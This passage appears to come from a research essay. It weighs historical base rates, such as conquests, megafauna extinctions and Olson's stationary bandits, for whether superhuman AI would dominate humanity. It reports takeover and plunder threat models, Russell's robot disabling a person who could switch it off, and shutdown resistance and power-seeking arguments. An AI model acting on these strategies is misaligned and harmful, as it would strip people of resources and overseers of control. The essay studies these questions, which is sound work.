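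In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would rather steal than buy, but would rather buy than be punished for stealing, so it buys if it believes the threat of punishment. It will believe the threat only if punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it. If a theft does people 10 units of harm and punishing it would do them 30, they will let it go, and the AI knows this. Small thefts may therefore continue even when governments are strong enough to prevent large ones.

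Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that it has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move what they can to the territory of a rival that takes less, so a patient AI does better by taking little enough that they stay. This resembles the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory that towns compete for residents through their taxes and services. Thompson's argument fails if the rivals collude, as European governments did over Africa at the Berlin conference, or if people can't leave.

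For the case where people are trapped under a single AI, Thompson relies on work by another economist, Mancur Olson. In 1993 Olson compared roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a bandit who settles down and takes a regular share. The settled bandit has reason to leave people enough to keep producing, and even to protect them from other thieves, because he will take part of whatever they produce later. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Thompson calls the AI's version of this incentive an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, which makes the AI "a rational autocrat".

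In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's study of trade in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Armed traders from the coast could easily rob the villages of the interior, which supplied ivory, rubber and wax. According to Leeson, the villagers therefore kept very little that was worth stealing. A trader who wanted ivory had to pay in advance and wait for the villagers to collect it. Once he had paid, he also had a reason to keep them alive and safe, because they owed him ivory.

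People could do the same to an AI by producing only what they need to live on until it pays for more. Suppose a later delivery of zinc is worth 50 to the AI after subtracting what it pays, and the AI could gain 40 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values a later delivery at least 80 percent as much as the same delivery now. Otherwise it will leave people alone, producing only enough to live on.

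Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but in his own payoffs people who trade on credit do better than those a single AI taxes. A more serious weakness is that he assumes an AI that doesn't want to trade will ignore people, and doesn't consider that it might want the land they live on.

Thompson concludes that three conditions must hold together for the worst outcome:

- People cannot credibly threaten to punish the AI.
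- They cannot escape to a rival.
- The AI is short-sighted, caring too little about what it could gain later.

Some safety researchers recommend giving AI systems only short-term goals, because such systems may have less reason to seek power. He therefore warns that this could backfire by making a powerful AI more like a roving bandit.

### When restraint pays

Suppose a ruler can take 100 units now and end all production, or take 40 units in every period, starting now. How the two compare depends on the ruler's discount factor, *d*, which measures patience. If *d* is 0.9, the ruler values a unit next period at 90 percent of a unit now. The regular income is then worth

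40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + … = 40/(1 − *d*)

This is more than 100 when *d* is above 0.6, so a fairly patient ruler holds back. If plundered people could still produce 20 units a period for the ruler, the ruler would hold back only if *d* were above 0.75. The less a ruler loses by plundering people, the more patient it has to be to spare them.

Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on how secure the ruler is. If there is a 50 percent chance each period that someone will replace the AI with a newer version, its effective discount factor is at most 0.5, and it should take the 100. Bengio and colleagues similarly worry that an AI expecting to be replaced might act against people urgently even if it wasn't sure of winning.

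The result reverses if the ruler can do without the people. Suppose machines could produce 60 units a period for the ruler on the same land, starting next period. If the machines cost nothing, the ruler should take the 100 and bring in the machines, however patient it is, because it then gets more in every period. Thompson rules this out by assuming that the AI always earns less after stealing than it would by taxing.

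Machines presumably cost something, though. If they cost 300 units, the ruler's three options are worth these amounts:

| Discount factor | Take 100 and end production | Take 40 every period | Take 100 and replace the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | −140 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 133 | −60 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 400 | 340 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 800 | 940 |

The people are now safe only if *d* is between 0.6 and about 0.92. An impatient ruler plunders them, and a very patient one invests in replacing them. Patience becomes a danger once the ruler has a better use for the land, although Thompson treats it as protection. The safe range shrinks as machines get cheaper and disappears at a price of 90 units.

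Thompson's main reply is comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave the job to them, because its computing power would be more valuable on other work. This is a sound reason for an AI to employ people who are already there, but it doesn't show that their work would be worth as much as the food, land and energy they need. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after tractors arrived, but farmers could still earn more by using the pasture for something else.

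Plantation slavery tests the same argument. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would feed, treat and even educate them as far as this raised what it could extract. Sugar planters in the Caribbean owned their workers outright and so had strong reason to value their future output. But for much of the eighteenth century, many planters found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep people healthy and let them raise children. Ships landed roughly a million captive Africans in Jamaica, and traders sold some of them on to other colonies. When Britain ended the trade in 1807, about 350,000 enslaved people lived in Jamaica. As the supply of captives became less certain, planters took more interest in keeping mothers and infants alive, as the argument predicts when replacement becomes expensive.

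Thompson only briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for example through pollution, and that people might then pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, because an AI that wants nothing people have would have no use for payment, and one that does want something may be strong enough to take it.

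### Ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that this isn't because ants have nothing useful to offer. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks or keeping other insects off crops. People couldn't get this work done by killing the ants or taking their food.

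Ants might even be cheap to hire. Grace roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants needs about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost $3, and the colony might work for $5. Meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day, so a colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Grace thinks people don't make this deal because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. Even a deal like "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides.

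AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle to trade doesn't apply to them. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Her argument is therefore stronger for a period when AI is very powerful but people still do some things better. She sees no reason to assume that such a period would be short or never happen.

Communication isn't enough to produce trade, though. People make themselves understood to dogs and horses, and some animals can learn to exchange tokens for food, but humans still mostly decide the terms and breed animals that will accept them. Communication isn't always necessary, either. Ants guard aphids from predators and carry them to new plants in return for the sugary liquid the aphids produce, and leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food. But these arrangements evolved slowly. Grace quotes an estimate that leafcutter ants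 took 30 million years to domesticate their fungus.

Talking lets people make promises, but humanity can't make one as a single party. If an AI offered to leave people alone in return for a piece of land, some people would probably refuse to leave the land or try to sabotage the AI. The AI would have to decide whether a bargain with the rest was worth the trouble.

### Does a bargain need a balance of power?

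Bengio and colleagues think people could strike a bargain with a self-preserving AI while it is useful to them and too weak to overpower them, but expect the bargain to last only until the AI can take over. The history of the mamluks fits this quite well. Al-Salih's soldiers kept their side of the arrangement while they depended on him, but killed his heir after he died.

Thompson and Olson show that a ruler whom nobody can resist may still spare people because he profits from them, as Feng did, so a balance of power isn't strictly necessary for the weak to be spared. Bengio and colleagues can accept this, because they allow that a predator spares prey it needs. They disagree with Thompson mostly about whether people would keep producing anything that an AI couldn't get more efficiently without them. Thompson's model assumes that they would.

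Thompson also suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a fair legal process, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of it. Rulers have done this, but their promises were more believable when someone else could enforce them. English kings had often failed to repay their lenders on time. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled much of the Crown's money, and within a few decades the government could borrow far more than before, at much lower rates. Lenders trusted the Crown more because it had less power to break its promises. An AI that nobody could constrain would lack this way of making its promises believable.

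## What base rate do the cases give, and can it set a default?

A base rate has to include cases without domination, such as mothers, cleaner fish and obedient armies, as well as conquests and extinctions. Nobody has made a count that broad. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) comes closest, collecting figures from past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. The figures vary so widely that the base rate depends mostly on which cases one chooses.

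### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that superhuman AI would drive humanity extinct, and the share of the resources now available to people that AI would come to control. He intends each estimate as a prior, a starting point that people can adjust for whatever is special about AI. He gives less weight to figures that nearly duplicate each other and to comparisons he finds unconvincing. He gives the most weight to newly intelligent species, followed by other known threats of extinction.

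These are his estimates for the first fifty years:

| Reference class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Resources, arithmetic mean | Resources, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | – | – |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.67% | 9.17% |
| Governments and companies | – | – | 20% | 29.4% |
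| AI systems so far | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Defective products | 2.29% | 0.0645% | – | – |

Some of these comparisons are loose. The figure for defective products is the share of cars, drugs and other goods with a serious fault, but a fault that leads to a car recall is far less serious than human extinction. The resources figure for inventions is really the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

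In the species class, the individual extinction figures range from 0 to 67 percent. The highest is the share of megafauna genera that disappeared after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff calls the whole exercise rough, and the document lists the arithmetic mean for this class as 6.69 percent in one place and 8.24 percent in another.

The arithmetic and geometric means differ so much because very low figures pull the geometric mean down much further. The arithmetic mean of a 50 percent chance and a 0.11 percent chance is about 25 percent. The geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from odds, is about 3 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure. It is unclear which mean is better here. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions about one event, but rates of megafauna loss and island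 bird loss aren't opinions about one event.

He also has to decide how much human history fifty years of AI corresponds to. Humans did almost nothing to other species in their first fifty years, so if AI moved at the same speed, the human cases would give a figure of about zero. Because AI might move much faster, he also measures time by the amount of computation. By that measure, he assumes fifty years is long enough for AI to match everything humans have done so far, so the historical losses count in full. For resources, he guesses that the two measures deserve equal weight, which cuts his long-run mean of 12 percent to about 6.

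The figures for resources also depend on which resource one measures. Freitas-Groff puts the share of land that humans use at 50 percent. But humans and their domestic animals make up only 4 percent of animal biomass (the combined weight of all animals) and 0.016 percent of all biomass. After further adjustments, his fifty-year figures for the species class range from 50 percent to less than one part in ten billion.

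Combining all the classes, he estimates the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03 to 4 percent. His mean estimates for AI's share of resources are about 16 to 26 percent. He considers this gap the distinctive result because it suggests that AI's control over the world would far exceed its chance of ending humanity.

But the gap comes from the classes other than species. In the species cases, the arithmetic mean for resources is slightly lower than the one for extinction. The other classes include figures such as government spending as a share of the US economy, which is a poor example of one party taking resources from another because governments are made up of people and spend much of their money on them. In a later discussion of his estimates, Freitas-Groff said that people could keep their autonomy even if AI controlled a large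 share of resources, as long as they decided how the AI used them.

### Which species belong in the count?

The high extinction figures come from looking only at humans. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by other intelligent species, so he also divides the human figures by the number of great apes and by the number of primates.

| Losses linked to humans | Divided among great apes | Divided among primates |
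|---|---|---|
| 50% of megafauna species | 6.25% (8 species) | 0.11% (450 species) |
| 67% of megafauna genera | 16.8% (4 genera) | 0.93% (72 genera) |
| 15.9% of mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 1.99% (8 species) | 0.035% (450 species) |

Including the other apes helps avoid selecting cases by their outcome. Humans are the one intelligent species that caused mass extinctions, so counting only humans can't show how often intelligent species cause them.

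Still, an average over all the apes describes a randomly chosen ape, while the argument from precedent concerns an agent far more capable than everything around it. Humans are the only ape that fits this description. Similarly, the average danger of all cats, most of which are small, is a poor guide to the danger of a tiger. Few people would worry about AI if its advantage over humans were no larger than an orangutan's advantage over other animals.

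Dividing by eight is also equivalent to assuming a 1 in 8 chance that AI would affect other species as humans did and a 7 in 8 chance that it would cause no extinctions, an assumption Freitas-Groff never defends. Putting the first chance at one half would give 25 percent instead of 6.25. People can reasonably disagree about that chance, but the number of living great ape species doesn't help estimate it. When biologists recognised a third species of orangutan in 2017, the number of great ape species rose from seven to eight, which by this method would have lowered the estimated risk from AI from 7.1 to 6.25 percent.

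The base rate also depends on which victims are counted. Half of megafauna species went extinct, but only about one bird species in nine did, and hardly any small mammals on the continents. Most adult humans weigh more than 44 kilograms, so they count as megafauna by weight. But there are more than eight billion humans, spread across every continent, and no mammoth population was nearly as large or widespread.

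Invasive species give a much lower figure than megafauna do. Freitas-Groff uses research on island birds suggesting that each introduced species of mammal predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it at all. But most of the invaders in this average probably lack the large structural advantages that Bengio and colleagues had in mind when they compared AI to an invasive species.

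A reader asked Freitas-Groff about extinct humans, who are closer to us than mammoths are. He replied that of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one had died out because of modern humans, or about 6 percent. He thought this estimate was too uncertain to include. The 18 also include many species that died out before modern humans could have met them. He named only two that modern humans might have driven extinct, Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*. If only those two are counted, one extinction would make the rate 50 percent. He also doesn't count absorption through interbreeding as extinction, and counting it could raise the rate further.

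### The reference class problem

A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers, the class of runners and the class of 60-year-old women. Each class has its own rate of heart disease, and none of these rates is simply her own risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as the theory that probabilities are just frequencies, which people sometimes blame for it. These other accounts include those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his argument and concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which objective facts should constrain our beliefs about a single case.

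The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For the runner, that might be women of her age who smoke and exercise. For AI, the most natural narrow class is machines that are better than their makers at nearly all kinds of thinking, but no such machine has existed. Widening the class to include intelligent species or conquering armies provides some cases, but it ignores much of what makes AI unusual.

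*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a prediction about one individual. An insurer can badly misjudge one customer and still do well overall. The first encounter between humans and a superhuman AI would happen only once, so a forecaster couldn't offset a mistake about it in this way.

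Forecasters have argued about this as a question about the outside view, which means predicting an event from how similar events turned out, without going into its details. The outside view often works very well. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. They had said they usually finished 1 day before, so they would have predicted better by relying on their past experience.

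Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepts this result for essays but denies that it extends to AI. He argues that a new essay is as similar to earlier essays as they are to one another, whereas nobody knows which past cases to compare with self-improving AI. One participant in the debate grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted another jump in the rate of growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would group it with the origin of life.

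Yudkowsky calls arguing over which reference class AI belongs to "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a different class. Once the outcome is known, someone can always say that AI was obviously similar to whichever class fits. He would rather reason about causes, even if that gives only vague predictions.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed about this on a mailing list. Yudkowsky wanted data that was close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that no case influences another and all of them come from the same process. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, thought this was too strict. He suggested counting how many past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events came true. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that if no reference class is immediately obvious, forecasters can't make one up and call it an outside view.

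Hanson is more convincing about independence, because people often learn from cases that are only somewhat similar. But his reference class contains every failed prophecy and every correct warning about a new technology, so its rate would be weak evidence about any particular prediction.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about meetings between societies, the reference class most relevant to the Aztecs and Incas. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson called previous contacts the obvious guide to contact with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances. He suspected that people often decide what they believe and then search for a reference class that supports it. By that standard, his later book with Soares needs more than the Aztec example to support its claim about what usually happens when technologically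 unequal groups meet.

Freitas-Groff has a fair reply to the complaint about reference class tennis. People who disagree about the right class can still rule out implausible ones and see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His figures show that people who rely heavily on what humans did to animals should be more worried about AI. That is useful, but it doesn't establish how much weight the animal case deserves.

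In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo distinguishes reference-class forecasting from reasoning by analogy. Reference-class forecasting needs more cases than an analogy does, and the cases must be more closely similar. By this standard, his own work on the conquistadors was an analogy. That was enough to support his claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but it wouldn't be enough to estimate a probability.

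### Ten cases or one?

Suppose historians agreed on ten encounters between unequal parties, and the stronger party dominated in nine. The simple rate is 90 percent, but with only ten cases, the true rate could be a good deal lower or higher.

A standard way to allow for this is to begin with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which Freitas-Groff uses for inventions. It works as if one had already seen half a case of domination and half a case without it. The estimated rate is then

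(dominations + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

For nine dominations in ten cases, this gives an estimated domination rate of 9.5/11, or about 0.86. There is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between about 0.62 and 0.99. On these numbers, domination is very likely the more common outcome.

But this calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If all ten had one underlying cause, they would amount to a single case, which we would count as a domination. The estimate would fall only slightly, to 1.5/2, or 0.75, but the 95 percent interval would widen to between about 0.15 and nearly 1. If the nine dominations shared a cause and the exception did not, we would have two cases with different outcomes. The estimate would then be 0.5, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.94.

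| How one counts the ten encounters | Estimated rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent cases, nine dominations | 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| One case, a domination | 0.75 | 0.15 to nearly 1 |
| Two cases, one domination | 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.94 |

The real cases are far from independent of each other. Pizarro copied Cortés. The 92 countries that western Europeans colonised fell to only eight powers, which learned from and competed with each other. *Homo sapiens* was the stronger party in every one of more than a thousand extinctions.

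The extinctions are good evidence that large, slow-breeding animals are vulnerable to a much more capable species. They are much weaker evidence about whether a different capable agent would behave as humans did, because humans are the only such agent in these cases. Similarly, if one burglar robs fifty houses, we learn a lot about how easy those houses are to enter but very little about how many people are burglars.

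Selection effects can distort the count even if the cases are independent. Suppose the stronger society dominated in 20 of 100 encounters between unequal societies. If historians recorded 90 percent of the dominations but only 10 percent of the other 80 encounters, they would know of 18 dominations and 8 other cases. They would think the stronger side dominated 69 percent of the time, when the true figure was 20 percent.

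These recording rates are invented, but real examples show the same bias. Far more people know about Cortés than about the Norse settlers who reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago. The Norse had iron weapons, which the local people lacked, but according to the sagas they left partly because the local people were hostile and outnumbered them.

Some selection effects instead hide cases of domination. A people that disappeared completely may have left nobody to describe what happened, and more than half of the bird extinctions that Cooke and colleagues estimate have left no known trace. So we can't assume that a complete record would make domination look rarer.

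Human extinction is a special case, because nobody would be alive to record it. Freitas-Groff counts nine kinds of past invention that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so the same formula gives 0.5/10, or 5 percent. But anyone looking back will find zero extinctions, however dangerous the inventions were. Freitas-Groff says the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and he thinks 5 percent is probably too high.

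### Barnett's two claims

Even if someone solved these problems and found a rate that most people accepted, concluding that domination happens by default would be a further step. Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquests, has argued against that step. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than many people in the debate and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

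One of Barnett's reasons, which he gave in a separate online exchange, is that taking over the world by force would take a lot of resources and might fail, and an AI that tried it would face resistance from other AIs as well as from people. An AI that wanted a vast number of paperclips could instead sell its work and buy them. Barnett also doubts that AIs would unite against humans, because a future war could easily have people and AIs on both sides.

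His critic replied that much the same was true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence harmed both sides, peaceful trade was possible, and no single human was in charge. Neanderthals still went extinct, which the critic attributed largely to modern humans' actions. The critic added that AIs might also compete with people for land and energy, and might soon greatly outnumber them.

Barnett answered by separating two claims:

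1. When two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence.
2. By default, the more intelligent population develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share the same values.

He accepts the first claim but denies the second, which he thinks many people worried about AI believe. Like Villa and Roebroeks, he thinks the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak. He grants that humanity may not last, and he doesn't claim that AI is safe.

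Barnett is right that one extinction can't establish a default, but the critic's argument doesn't need it to. If Neanderthals died out even though fighting brought losses and trade was possible, then those conditions don't guarantee survival, and Barnett's argument is less reassuring than it first seemed. The critic also called the comparison imperfect and only one reason among several.

Another reason the Neanderthals are a poor test of Barnett's argument is that he was talking about deliberate takeover, and modern humans may have replaced them without any plan, through migration, interbreeding or slightly better survival. If so, the damage done by war didn't affect the outcome, and avoiding war isn't enough to keep the weaker side safe.

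Barnett also argues that if powerful agents with different values usually tried to take over, history would contain far more attempts than it does. He points out that he doesn't fully share the values of almost anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. But most people live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws that protect them. An Inca in 1535, during the Spanish conquest, could not have said the same. Barnett's reference class contains many everyday cases, but most of them lack the large inequality of power that makes people worry about AI.

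It also matters whether the default outcome is supposed to be takeover or extinction. In a related discussion, someone imagined bringing back Neanderthals engineered to be smarter and stronger than modern humans, who could defeat humanity if they united. The writer thought it unlikely that they would exterminate everyone, even if their values were quite different. Another participant agreed that extinction was unlikely after a takeover, but considered a takeover reasonably likely. The past cases fit this distinction better than they fit Barnett's second claim, which is only about extinction. At some point, Western Europeans ruled 83 percent of the countries in the colonial data, but most of the peoples they ruled survived.

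### What a default needs

In drug development, the default rests on a base rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so an investor should expect a new one to fail. The investor can reasonably ask for evidence before expecting anything else, because there are thousands of past cases, companies test the drugs in much the same way, and the new drug is probably similar to the old ones.

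To make domination the default expectation for AI, one would similarly need a rate above one half and good reason to think that AI is like the earlier cases. A high rate can't make up for a weak likeness. Suppose that stronger parties dominated in 86 percent of past encounters, and that there is a 30 percent chance that AI resembles them in the ways that mattered. Suppose also that if it doesn't resemble them, the chance of domination is 10 percent. The overall chance is then

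(0.30 × 0.86) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.328

With these rates, domination would be a serious possibility but not the expected outcome. The overall chance passes one half only if AI is more likely than not to resemble the past cases. People who agree completely about the history may therefore still disagree about domination, only because they disagree about the 30 percent chance that AI resembles those cases.

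A default can have a moral basis instead of a statistical one. Courts in many countries convict most people who stand trial, but they still presume each defendant innocent because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong and the state has far more power than the defendant. Someone could likewise argue that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe, since the companies create the risk and everyone else bears it. Like the presumption of innocence, that is a reasonable rule about who should provide evidence, but it doesn't make disaster probable.

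The way someone sets out an argument can also shift the burden of proof. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks humanity will survive must reject one of the premises, and so has to explain how humanity survives. There might be a scientific barrier to making AI that powerful, or governments might ban the research. The AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

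The list of four survival stories doesn't by itself make destruction likely, although asking for a survival story makes it look as though destruction happens unless something prevents it. If each story has a 50 percent chance of coming true when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has only a 10 percent chance, that figure rises to about 66 percent. The argument depends on these estimates, which its two premises don't supply.

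Carlsmith instead asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. He got his original 5 percent by multiplying his estimates for six premises, which were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. This method can make disaster look too unlikely, because people may forget other routes to it or underestimate how often several steps go wrong together. Using survival stories can make disaster look too likely, because people may overlook other ways to survive.

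One critic of *AI Survival Stories* objected that AIs might want some power without wanting it enough to exterminate humanity, and compared them with nation-states, which compete for power though hardly any try to kill everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues reply that over a long enough period, nation-states do pose a serious risk of catastrophes on the scale of extinction. Even if that is true, it is much better evidence of a continuing risk than a reason to expect catastrophe by default.

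On the evidence so far, past cases don't establish extinction as the default. The weaker side usually survived, even when the stronger side did it great harm, except among the largest animals and on some islands. The case for expecting humans to lose control is stronger, because rates of domination were high in the two best-documented groups, large animals and colonised countries. But the cases within each group share one main cause, and neither group includes an agent that the weaker side built. Until someone shows that this difference matters little, the rates can't put the burden of proof on people who expect humans to stay in control. Those people can't claim a default either, because they have no base rate for humans controlling something much more capable than themselves.

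### Precaution without a default

The Netherlands designed some of its coastal defences for a storm expected only once in 10,000 years. The Dutch don't presume that it will come this year, but they pay for the defences because a flood would be terrible and the defences work.

The same reasoning can justify precautions against AI even if domination is unlikely. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction, and extinction would be 10,000 times as bad as losing one unit of money. If the risk is 0.524 percent, Freitas-Groff's geometric mean for the species cases, the precaution is worth up to about 5 units. At 6.69 percent, his arithmetic mean, it is worth up to about 67.

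A precaution with a downside of 1 unit is worth taking under either estimate, but a downside of 20 units is justified under only one of them, so the base rate still matters. The case for a modest safety test for new AI systems depends little on the dispute over defaults, but justifying a halt to AI development for decades requires a higher estimate of the risk or a very effective ban.

This kind of argument could seem to justify almost any demand if someone paired a minute probability with an enormous enough loss, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Freitas-Groff thinks AI isn't a case of this, because ordinary reference classes already give risks well above minute. He also says most of these classes don't support a greater than even chance of doom. Together, these conclusions are close to the position of Barnett's critic, whose argument needed only a real risk.

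Even when the stakes are high, though, a precaution still has to work. If one careful company pauses and a less careful one overtakes it, the pause could increase the danger. A long delay would also postpone any medical advances from AI, and some people would die in the meantime. Knowing how often stronger parties dominated weaker ones doesn't settle how large either effect would be.

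## Which features of the past cases carry over to AI?

The past cases are good evidence about AI only if AI shares the features that decided their outcomes. It shares some, such as the ability to win human allies, and lacks others, such as a body that evolved to compete for food. A few features matter much more for whether people would keep control than for whether they would survive.

The last column compares AI with a past stronger party that had an equally large advantage in capability.

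| Feature | Role in past cases | Does AI have it? | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Evolved needs, and ambition for land, wealth and status | No evolved drives, but its goals could give it reasons to seek power | Lower, by an unknown amount |
| Origin | The weaker party never built the stronger one | People build, train and test AI | Lower, if they can find and correct mistakes |
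| Dependence on the weaker party | Often kept conquered people alive, but rarely free | Almost total now, less with automation | Lower for extinction, much less so for loss of control |
| Competition for resources | Worst where the stronger party wanted the same land | Partial overlap in energy, land and work | Low now, higher with automation |
| Copying | Large populations replaced small ones | Very fast, but limited by computer chips | Higher |
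| Speed | Societies with time to adapt did better | Fast thinking, slower physical action | Higher |
| Human allies | Decisive in Mexico and Peru | Yes | Higher for loss of control |
| Disease | Caused most deaths in the Americas | No accidental infection | Lower |
| Merging | Left the weaker side with descendants | No interbreeding | Removes one way to survive in part |
| Foresight | Rare among the weaker parties | People have many warnings | Lower, if they act on them |

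### Motive

The stronger parties of the past were all animals or groups of people, shaped by natural selection to survive and reproduce. AI has no such history. Zador and LeCun (2019) argue in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that it therefore has no survival instinct and no wish to dominate anyone. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. People choose what an AI's intelligence is for, whereas intelligence in animals evolved because it helped them survive and reproduce.

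Stuart Russell disagreed in an online argument reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot that cares only about fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that lets the robot switch off the person first. If the person has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robot, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 percent. The robot therefore presses it, even without fearing death or wanting power.

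Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5 percent chance that someone would destroy the robot, its chance of success would fall to 95 percent and it should leave the person alone. Russell's example proves that a machine can have a reason to attack people without any drive to dominate them, but not how often real AI systems would have such a reason. But in Zador's reply, people's safety depends on their ability to retaliate, and they would lose that protection if AI became strong enough.

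Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the last. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to self-preservation. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how much it cares about each.

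Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a well-known result of this kind in 2021, based on counting possible goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose between outcomes A and B. The three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and shutdown comes first in only two. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, shutdown would come first in only 1 percent of the rankings. Most possible goals therefore favour staying on.

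Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, so what most other possible goals would favor tells us little about what it will do. He also shows that counting outcomes can give a strange result. If engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge collection of harmless states that an agent can never leave, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. Either engineers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to an agent's goals.

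Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the thesis. He argues that even if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, it would often be likely to choose the option that gives it more power. But many options can't be ranked by power, because an agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few rare successes.

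Tarsney thinks the prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. The prediction is weak if many strong powers exist and seeking more power is dangerous. Europeans in Asia likewise tended to hold back until they were strong enough to win.

An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each happy to accept whatever the others suggest. Each has complete power over the toppings, and none has disempowered anyone. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

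The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he concludes that we shouldn't put the chance that an agent with unknown desires will act to promote its own survival above 50%, although he finds some bias towards keeping options open. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but it falls far short of showing that domination is the default.

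The effort a takeover requires also matters. Grace says that controlling the universe would probably help her find romance, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. Taking over would presumably be easier for a superintelligence, but nobody knows whether it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for most goals.

### Selection among AI systems

Even if AI begins without a survival instinct, it could acquire something similar through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that natural selection doesn't require biology, only variation between individuals, some resemblance between each generation and the next, and traits that affect how widely individuals spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies make different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well.

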